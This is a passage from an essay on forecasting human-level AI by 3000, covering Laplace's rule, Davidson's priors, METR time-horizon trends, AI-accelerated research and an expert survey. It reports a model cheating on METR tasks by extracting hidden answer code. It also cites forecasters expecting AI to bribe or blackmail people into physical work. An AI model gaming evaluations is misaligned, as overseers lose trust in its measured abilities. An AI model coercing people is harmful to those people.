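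Yudkowsky also objected that if AI took another fifty years, then two days before it arrived the rule would still put it a hundred years away. He had made a similar point in a comment on Aaronson's 2008 post, saying that heavier-than-air flight still looked fifty years off, or impossible, when it was five years off. He thought Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away.

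This is a strong objection to using elapsed time to predict a date, but someone who predicts a wait of another hundred years two days before the machine arrives is still right that it will arrive by 3000.

### A fixed chance every year

A simpler method is to assume the same hazard rate every year. In the earlier example, a hazard of 0.1% a year gave about a 62% chance over the 974 years to 3000. A hazard of 0.01% gives only about 9%, and 0.5% gives 99%. These illustrative hazards are all small enough that a person might round them to zero when thinking about next year. Hardly anyone could explain why they chose 0.01% rather than 0.5%, yet that choice changes the forecast for 3000 from about 9% to 99%.

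Assuming a constant hazard also means never lowering the estimate after failure. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, gives an extreme example. A chance of 1 in 300 per year may be a reasonable starting point, but it would be silly to still believe it after 10,000 years of serious effort had produced nothing.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to learn from a run of identical results. He imagined somebody who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past *N* days, and asked how confident this person should be that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace supposed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that at the outset every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each sunrise then makes the high values more credible. After *N*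 sunrises, the probability of another is

(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

It is as if the person had seen two extra days before the first real one, one with a sunrise and one without.

For AI, each year without success corresponds to a sunrise. After 64 failed years, at the end of 2020, the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year, and Davidson calculates a chance of about 20% by 2036. If 2026 also ends without human-level AI, the number of failed years will be 70, and the same rule will give a 93% chance of success by 3000. Yudkowsky's version gives a similar result because the two formulas are nearly the same.

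Davidson shows that the rule starts out absurdly optimistic. Somebody who applied it at Dartmouth in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on how she divided up the time. It would have been 83% if she had counted every two years as one attempt, and 99% if she had counted every month as one. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Seventy years of failure reduce the rule's excessive optimism but don't remove it.

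### Davidson's first-year chance

Davidson replaces the 50% with a number based on experience of other projects. He imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956 and has heard only how much time, labour and computing power have gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. This person doesn't know about chess programs or chatbots. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

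Let *p* be the chance this person would have given to success in the first year. In the version Davidson mostly uses, 1/*p* − 1 is the number of years after which she would have expected AGI with 50% probability. A *p* of 1/300, for example, means even odds of success within 299 years. After 70 failed years, the chance that nobody succeeds in the next *m* years is

(1/*p* − 1 + 70) / (1/*p* − 1 + 70 + *m*)

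Laplace's rule is the special case in which *p* is 1/2. A smaller *p* makes failure less surprising, so the person lowers her estimate less after each one. Seventy failures cut the yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72 if *p* is 1/2, but only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370 if *p* is 1/300.

Davidson chooses *p* by comparing AI with four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
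|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; cautiously 1 in 300; optimistically 1 in 50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

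For the first class, he lists eleven major advances in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. He uses the second to answer the objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic. He assumes history contains two transformations on that scale, and AGI in a given year can't be more likely than a transformation of any kind. He uses the third to check the whole method. If researchers are pursuing about ten transformative technologies and we expect fewer than one to arrive in a decade, we can't give each of them a high yearly chance. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

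Davidson calls all four arguments "fairly weak". He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value. On its own, this central value gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He then averages over several versions of the model, including some that count researchers or computing power instead of years, and reaches 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2100 are 5% and 35%.

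Extending the calendar-year formula to 3000 gives about 73% for *p* = 1/300 and 48% for *p* = 1/1000. These figures are again illustrations, since Davidson built the model to forecast the next few decades and has no strong intuitions about its long tail. Most of his other choices matter little for 2036 but a good deal for 3000. For instance, he thinks it would also be reasonable to count each failed year double. With *p* = 1/300, that lowers the forecast for 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%, but the forecast for 3000 from 73% to about 57%.

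A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an Epoch AI article copied to the forum LessWrong, calls the method "useless" because there was never a clear-cut "first trial" that could have a sensible probability. Nobody at Dartmouth made one attempt at AGI per year, but the model doesn't require separate trials. Davidson points out that we can treat the formula as a spread of guesses about how long the whole project will take. The question then becomes how many years a sensible person in 1956 would have allowed for even odds of success, which is hard to answer but still meaningful.

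### Allowing for impossibility

All the forecasts so far assume that somebody will eventually succeed if people keep trying. To allow for the chance that human-level AI is impossible, we have to multiply them by the probability that it is possible, which the previous section called *q*. But *q* should fall over time if attempts keep failing, because every failure is some evidence that the goal is impossible. That evidence is stronger the more we expected success by now.

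Suppose somebody in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, the figure in Davidson's low estimate. The last column shows the forecast for 3000 after updating that 20% on seventy years without AGI.

| First-year chance *p* | By 3000, if AGI is possible | Chance now that AGI is impossible | By 3000, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 93% | 95% | 5% |
| 1/300 | 73% | 24% | 55% |
| 1/1000 | 48% | 21% | 38% |

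The forecast from Laplace's rule changes from the most optimistic in the table to the most pessimistic. Someone who thought that AGI, if possible, would almost certainly arrive within a few decades has to conclude from its absence that it is probably impossible. Davidson takes this as a reason to reject high values of *p*, and he is surely right, because seventy years of failure don't justify 95% confidence that a machine will never match a human brain. The forecasts in the other two rows are much more stable, so an optimist would do better to defend one of them than to rely on Laplace's 93%.

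### Collapse and permanent bans

A second correction accounts for events that would end the attempt. Chalmers distinguishes these from events that only delay AI. Davidson counts a year as a trial only if somebody does research in it, so a temporary ban pauses the count of trials. With *p* = 1/300, a worldwide ban lasting two hundred years would lower the forecast for 3000 from 73% to 68%.

A collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a ban that nobody ever lifts, is much worse. Let *c* be the yearly chance of such an event, and go back to a constant hazard *h* for success. Whichever happens first decides the outcome. The chance that success comes first, and within *n* years, is approximately

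*h* / (*h* + *c*) × (1 − e^(−(*h* + *c*)*n*))

The first factor is the chance that success comes before the other event, and the second is the chance that either event happens within *n* years. The table shows the chance of success by 3000 for made-up values of *h* and *c*.

| Yearly chance of success | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.01% | *c* = 0.1% | *c* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9% | 9% | 6% | 2% |
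| 0.1% | 62% | 60% | 43% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 83% | 50% |

With *c* at 0.01%, civilisation has about a 9% chance of meeting such an end by 3000 if nobody builds the AI first, and the forecasts barely change. At 0.1%, that chance is 62%. This correction lowers the forecast much only for someone who is very pessimistic about civilisation or very confident that bans would be permanent. Allowing more time would not then solve the problem. If *h* and *c* are equal, for example, the chance of success can never rise above 50%, even in a million years.

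The formula assumes the two hazards are independent, but they may not be. In a century of rapid technical progress, success would be more likely, and a war that destroyed civilisation might be too.

### When the clock started

Dartmouth is a natural starting point, but Davidson also considers 1945, when the first digital computer was built, and 1650, when philosophers were beginning to treat rational thought as a system of symbols. One could even argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. With *p* = 1/300, the forecast for 3000 is 75% if the attempt began in 2000 and 59% if it began in 1650. If it began in 5000 BC, the forecast drops to 12% because there have been about seven thousand failures.

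The last figure depends on counting a year in the Bronze Age as much as 2026, when thousands of people work on AI full time. Davidson corrects for this by weighting the early years by world population, economic growth or technological progress. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the forecast for 3000 is between 62% and 66%. So the choice of start date has little effect on the forecast as long as we weight the early years sensibly.

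### Counting effort instead of years

The same correction causes more trouble when we apply it to the future. If a year with little research should count for less than a year with a lot, perhaps we should count research instead of years. Davidson prefers to count each 1% increase in the total AI research ever done, measured in researcher-years. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 then counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. He chose percentages because technical progress tends to need more and more research, as it has with computer chips.

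This raises the estimated chance of AGI in the next few decades. The number of AI researchers has been growing faster than is usual in research, so the total rises by 1% many times a year, and Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 goes from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system raises it to 15%.

For the year 3000, the effect reverses, because this growth has to stop. American research as a whole grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. If the number of AI researchers grew at that rate from 2100 to 3000, it would increase about 30 million billion times. Davidson therefore considers a case in which the number grows until 2100 and then stays constant. Each 1% increase in the total then takes longer than the one before, because the same number of people are adding to a larger total.

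If growth is 4.3% a year until 2100, the nine centuries from 2100 to 3000 contain only as many 1% increases as 87 years of the earlier growth. With *p* equivalent to 1/300, the forecast for 3000 then falls from 73% to about 30%. If growth is 12.9% a year until 2100, the forecast is about 40%.

This is the most serious objection to relying on the length of a millennium. Anyone who argues that a thousand years is plenty of time is assuming that the later centuries will contribute about as much as the earlier ones, but the later ones might contribute very little. The number of researchers could keep growing after the human population levels off, though, if software can do some of the research. A forecaster who wants to use the full 974 years has to explain why progress would continue throughout.

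### Which past projects are like AI?

The choice of reference class remains the weakest part of Davidson's method. His most informative class leaves out the fields that failed, which he tries to allow for in his cautious estimate. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the last of these, thousands of years after the first stories about it. The reviewers also suggested looking at the time between an idea and a working machine, as between the ancient Greeks and the Wright brothers for flight, or between Charles Babbage and Alan Turing for computers. Davidson isn't sure what values of *p* these classes would give.

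Michael Vassar disagreed with Aaronson in a comment on the 2008 post, saying he could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia. The first point has some force, but the second has almost none because organised science is only about four hundred years old.

If Aaronson was right and a sensible person in 1956 would have allowed 3,000 years for even odds, Davidson's formula, counting calendar years, gives about a 24% chance of human-level AI by 3000. Leaving out the seventy years of failure raises this to 25%. For someone who would have allowed 299 years, the figures are 73% and 77%. Counting the years of failure changes either forecast by only a few points, while changing the first guess about how hard the problem is changes it by about fifty.

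## What present progress in AI adds

Davidson's imaginary person has never heard of chess programs or chatbots. Real forecasters know about both and have several years of measurements of what AI systems can do. Some researchers now expect human-level AI within a few years because of those measurements. For a forecast to the year 3000, the measurements matter mainly as evidence about whether the methods companies use today will ever produce human-level AI.

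### From a trend to a date

To forecast from a trend, you need a quantity that somebody has measured, its growth rate, a threshold that stands for human-level AI, and an assumption that the growth will last until the threshold. If the quantity is *x* today, the threshold is *X*, and the quantity doubles every *d* years, the wait is

*d* × log₂(*X* / *x*)

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task that an AI system completes about half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In March 2026, METR estimated it at about 12 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

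The next table shows when the horizon would reach three thresholds if it grew from there with a constant doubling time. In METR's data, the horizon has doubled about every seven months over the long run and about every four months more recently. The two-year column uses a much slower rate for comparison.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
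| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 2028 | 2030 | 2040 |
| One 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.7 | 2030 | 2033 | 2051 |
| Eight billion careers | 45.6 | 2041 | 2052 | 2117 |

The last threshold is a single task that would take roughly everyone alive today, working together, a whole career to finish. Human-level AI would not need to handle a task nearly that large, yet even the slowest trend reaches this threshold by 2117. Someone who predicts a specific date has to defend both a threshold and a growth rate, but a prediction for the year 3000 depends almost entirely on whether the growth lasts.

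### Counting the brain's calculations

Before METR's measurements existed, forecasters usually relied on trends in the price of computing. They estimated how much computation a human brain does and projected the year in which that much would become affordable. Muehlhauser lists several such estimates from a 2015 post by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts.

One method, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, implied that a brain's worth of computing already cost about $3 an hour. Moravec himself had said in 2009 that $1,000 would not buy a computer equal to a brain for another 20 to 30 years. Another calculation implied that AI would compete with a person earning $100 an hour at some point between 2027 and 2055. A third put the key date at around 2019, and a fourth put it between 2042 and 2087.

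Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, but if the cost of computing halves every two years, an estimate that is a thousand times too low makes the predicted date only about twenty years too early. Using the brain's computation as the threshold for human-level AI is a bigger problem. If a brain's worth of computing cost $3 an hour in 2015, plenty of people could have afforded it, yet nobody had human-level AI. Most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to seemed to expect software to be the main obstacle. As an example, he notes that engineers had probably had the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while but couldn't build a tiny robot that looked after itself outdoors. Forecasters who tried to allow for the difficulty of software added a number that, as far as he could tell, was based on intuition.

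Newer forecasting models also track investment in hardware and the computing used to train AI systems. Sarma and colleagues report that these models and prediction markets now give central estimates in the 2030s, but they criticize the influential models for lacking independent validation. Tracking training makes more sense than tracking the brain, because developers have built better systems by training them with more computing, though forecasters still have to guess how much training is enough.

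### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR's approach avoids that guess by measuring what systems do. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and records how long each task takes them. An AI system then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, roughly of the form

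P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long an AI system spends working, which is usually several times shorter. The system also doesn't succeed half the time on every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

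The growth rate depends on the period and the tasks. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, which raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The change shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the two estimates covered mostly the same AI systems. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

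Horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, as METR has warned since May 2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them, so the times for the other 26 are estimates. The newest systems also fail so few tasks that there is little data for fitting the top of the curve. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

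Cheating makes the numbers even less certain. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one task extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

Despite this noise, at least one careful forecaster has concluded that she underestimated the trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15. The record was then about five hours. By early March, when she reviewed the prediction in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the record was already about 12 hours. She didn't take that figure literally, but she thought her forecasts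 for software were much too conservative.

### Tasks nobody can mark automatically

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Most jobs, by contrast, involve other people, knowledge of earlier decisions, and results that are hard to score. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

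This gap may be temporary, or it may reflect something that present methods can't learn. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for successful attempts. The method works best when a computer can recognise success immediately. A computer can't do that for a decision about which research project to start, because the results may take years to appear.

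METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks to its collection. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used the expanded collection for their latest update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the systems are weaker at tasks that require judgment. In one such task, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

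These systems are improving at judgment too. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier such designs were "clearly below the bar". But nobody can project a date from two verbal grades the way they can from a trend measured in hours.

A very low score doesn't prove a limit either. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark covering eleven valuable fields, including law, biology and chip design, on which the best model scores 12%. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often get close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. GDPx was less than a month old when METR published its update, so the 12% score is better evidence of what AI could do in November 2026 than of what it will be able to do in 2028, let alone 3000.

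### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI systems could speed up AI research long before they can cause Good's intelligence explosion. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewed about fifteen key employees, and examined internal data, including the scores of unreleased models.

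The team relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. It reflects only the abilities that those benchmarks measure, so it shares their bias towards questions with clear answers.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were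 1.3 or 3.

The evidence changed quickly. Mowshowitz recalls that six weeks earlier, the estimate in the technical document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 was a speedup of at least 1.5. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the new figure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Chalmers's warning about scales also applies, because the index has no natural unit and a different scale could increase, reduce or remove the acceleration.

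Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the published version "is missing too much". Even Cotra, who was among those most alarmed by the evidence, wanted far more of it made public.

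The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. They may be exaggerating, but a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI does 55% of the work twelve times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes half as long. Even if AI did its part instantly, the overall speedup would rise only from 2 to 2.2. To go much faster, Anthropic would have to hand over more of the remaining 45% to AI, and METR heard that most of the acceleration still came from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

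So a doubling of speed doesn't show that improvement has become self-sustaining. That would require each gain to produce another at least as large, as in Chalmers's proportionality thesis. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it was not confident in its latest view.

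### What happens on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how AI agents perform on the work its own researchers do. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

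If we fit METR's curve to these numbers, using the middle of each range as the task length, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes in March to about two and a quarter hours in October, doubling every five months. That is close to the pace on METR's benchmark, though the horizon is much shorter. At 80% reliability, however, the horizon barely grows, from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. This is a crude estimate from two points on each curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data.

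In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He thinks benchmarks select for neat tasks because a computer has to mark the answers. He also thinks forecasters built their models before anyone had data from real work and should revise them now that some exists.

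A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would make little difference to a forecast. If a real task were as hard as a benchmark task 32 times as long, AI would need five more doublings to do it, which would take 20 months at the recent pace. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is more damaging, because the benchmark trend could then continue while performance on real work hardly improved. He may be right about the last few months, but five months is a very short record.

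### Why the growth can't last

Part of the recent acceleration may come from a one-time shift of computing toward reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company that raises this share from 1% to 10% gives reinforcement learning ten times as much computing without a bigger budget. Once the share reaches 50%, the company can at most double it, and any further increase requires more chips, electricity and money. Anthropic's figures for October show no such slowdown yet, but the forecast period runs through 2027.

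Growth in spending has similar limits. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. At that monthly growth rate, the figure would reach about $780,000 a day after one year and over $250 million a day after two. Growth will slow long before then because nobody will pay that much.

A time horizon that doubled every seven months until 3000 would double about 1,670 times, and the resulting number of hours would have more than 500 digits. Nothing in the physical world grows like that for a thousand years. The trend will therefore either reach human level within decades or end before it gets there, because growth stops or slows drastically. If the horizon doubled every forty years from now on, for example, it would reach a working year in about 2320. Measurements of the current trend can't show whether a slower one will replace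 it.

### Present methods or something else

Let *q* now be the chance that present methods, with ordinary improvements, lead to human-level AI by 3000. (In earlier sections, *q* was the chance that human-level AI is possible at all.) Let *r* be the chance that something else succeeds by 3000 if present methods stall. The probability of human-level AI by 3000 is then

P = *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*

| | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
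|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.1 | 19% | 55% | 91% |
| *q* = 0.5 | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| *q* = 0.8 | 82% | 90% | 98% |

If *r* is 0.5, someone very doubtful about present methods gives a forecast of 55%, and someone confident in them gives 90%. Their estimates of *q* differ by 70 percentage points, but their forecasts for the year 3000 differ by only 35.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind lean towards a high *q*. They see no fundamental blocker that would keep AI at the human level under the current paradigm, and they think powerful AI by 2030 is plausible. They work for a company that is trying to build it, and failing to see an obstacle is weaker evidence than showing that none exists. But they know the methods well, and measurements since then have mostly supported their view.

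The doubling time has little effect on *q*, although it is what people argue about most. Whether the horizon doubles every four months or every seven, it reaches a working year by 2030 if nothing stops it. Tests of judgment are more informative because they could reveal an ability that present methods never produce. Suppose you start with *q* at 0.5 and think that METR's failure to get one useful test design out of an AI system is twice as likely if present methods will stall as if they will succeed. Your *q* then falls to one third. With *r* at 0.5, your forecast for 3000 falls only from 75% to 67%, though the same result would probably change your forecast for 2030 a good deal.

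No benchmark measures *r*. The estimates from elapsed time are a starting point, but a stall would lower them, as any failure does, and would lower them more if companies had spent enormous sums. On the other hand, the stalled systems would still exist, and a program that does half of a scientist's work could help people find a different approach, even if it could never do the other half.

Someone who thinks that language models are the wrong path can therefore still expect human-level AI by 3000. A researcher might give language models a 10% chance of reaching it by then and, if they fail, give other methods a 90% chance. Her forecast would be 91%. A colleague who gives language models an 80% chance, and other methods only a 10% chance if language models fail, would forecast 82%.

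## What experts and forecasters say about distant dates

A forecaster can't use benchmarks to predict what will happen if present methods stall, so she may want to ask people who study AI or are good at forecasting. Most surveys of these people cover the next few decades. The closest thing to a survey about the year 3000 is a small study that includes some questions about the period up to 3023. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict the future, ran it in April and May 2023 and published it in March 2024 as the report by Rosenberg and colleagues.

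### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly changed these forecasts. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments, so FRI followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which a smaller group of people who disagreed had more time to work out together what evidence would change their minds.

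FRI chose the sceptics from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. This selection suits a study of disagreement, but we can't use either group's median to estimate what AI experts in general believe.

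The project lasted eight weeks. Participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The sceptics and the worried group barely converged. The sceptics' median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, not to anything a sceptic had told them. Such stalemates are fairly common. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, only about 34% reported that anyone's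 beliefs had shifted, while 41% gave answers too complicated to count either way.

### Where the two groups agree

The questions about the next thousand years came from a participant, who suggested a survey on the long-term effects of AI. The table gives the median answers to that survey, along with the final forecasts of existential catastrophe.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
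| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. "Severe harm" also includes AI cutting the human population to less than half its 2023 level, or reducing well-being in the median country below 4 on a ten-point scale. (The median country at the time was Bolivia, with a score of about 5.7.)

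80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents as its main lesson that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. That is right, but most of the agreement comes from counting more outcomes rather than allowing more time. By 2100, the worried group's median is about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe, but less than five times as high for severe harm. Over a thousand years, that second ratio falls to 1.3.

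The sceptics' 30% may also understate the risk they reported. It comes from their median 70% chance of avoiding severe harm for the whole thousand years, but their medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, about the same as the worried group's total. The two figures can differ without anyone having made a mistake, because each median can come from a different person. With eleven people in a group, a difference of ten percentage points doesn't mean much.

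For a forecast to the year 3000, the first row is the most useful, because the chance by 3000 must be at least as high as the figure there. But "powerful AI" only has to beat people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, so it could exist without being human-level AI. The survey also assumed that nothing other than AI would wipe out humanity, and it would count powerful AI as having arrived only if more than 60% of a panel of American economists agreed that it had.

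FRI picked the sceptics because they doubted that AI would kill everyone, not for any doubt that it would be built. Their 90% therefore shouldn't be read as a reluctant concession, which would have made it stronger evidence.

### Why the sceptics said 2450

The sceptics expected powerful AI this century, but their median date for AI displacing humans was four centuries later than the worried group's. The sceptics' two forecasts are consistent because displacement requires much more. A system that beats people in 96% of cognitive domains counts as powerful AI even if nobody uses it outside a laboratory. AI displaces humans only if it has at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023.

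Rosenberg and colleagues read the sceptics' written explanations and interviewed three of them to find out why they expected powerful AI to take so long. Some expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. Some thought that machines would be slow to acquire physical skills and would need those skills to control resources. Two said that there was a limit to what AI could learn from text, and that they would change their views if it could learn from sensory data as people do. The sceptics also thought that society might decide not to use powerful AI, or might find it too expensive. They gave a median chance of about 20% that it would be developed by 2100 but not widely deployed, compared with 4% in the worried group.

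The worried participants expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, so that much more capable systems would soon follow. They also thought AI wouldn't need robots, because it could bribe or blackmail people into doing physical work. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens after AI reaches roughly human level, and the passage of time and current benchmarks provide little evidence about that.

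AI could cause severe harm while people remained in charge. For example, a government could use powerful AI to run a surveillance state so oppressive that well-being collapsed. The sceptics thought this kind of deliberate misuse more likely by 2100 than the worried participants did (4% against 2%). So the two groups could give similar total probabilities of severe harm over a thousand years even though they disagreed about when, or whether, machines would take over.

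The question about displacement is also ambiguous, as Ryan Greenblatt complained in a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the forum post that announced the study. It is unclear whether AI has displaced people if they follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully represent their interests, or if they gradually turn themselves into artificial intelligences. Greenblatt thought these cases had little to do with how powerful AI would be. They may still have affected the answers, because some sceptics did expect people and AI to merge gradually.

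It would therefore be wrong to cite 2450 as the sceptics' date for superhuman AI. FRI says it would still like to find out when the sceptics expect superintelligence to arrive.

### What "never" means in a survey

Three of the eleven sceptics said AI would never displace humans, seven named a year, and one didn't answer. "Never" counts as later than any year, so the median of the ten answers is halfway between the fifth and sixth earliest years. If that median is 2450, the sixth year can't be later than 2877, because the fifth can't be earlier than 2023. So six or seven of the ten expected displacement by 3000. If two of the seven had answered "never" instead, there would have been no median year.

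When someone answers "never" to a question about dates, Rosenberg and colleagues take it to mean that the person thinks displacement is less than 50% likely ever to happen. So someone who gives it a 45% chance by 3000 and no chance afterwards should answer "never", and so should someone who gives it a 1% chance.

Leaving these answers out would make the group look more confident. The median of the seven years can't be later than 2450 and may be much earlier. A median that excludes everyone who doubts an event will happen is poor evidence of whether it will happen.

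If a survey asks for the year by which the chance of human-level AI reaches 90%, a respondent who thinks there is a 30% chance that such AI is impossible has no year to give. She can write "never", skip the question, or name a very distant year, and an analyst might treat each response differently. Asking for the probability by a fixed year avoids this problem, but it gives estimates only for the years included in the survey.

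### The AI Impacts surveys

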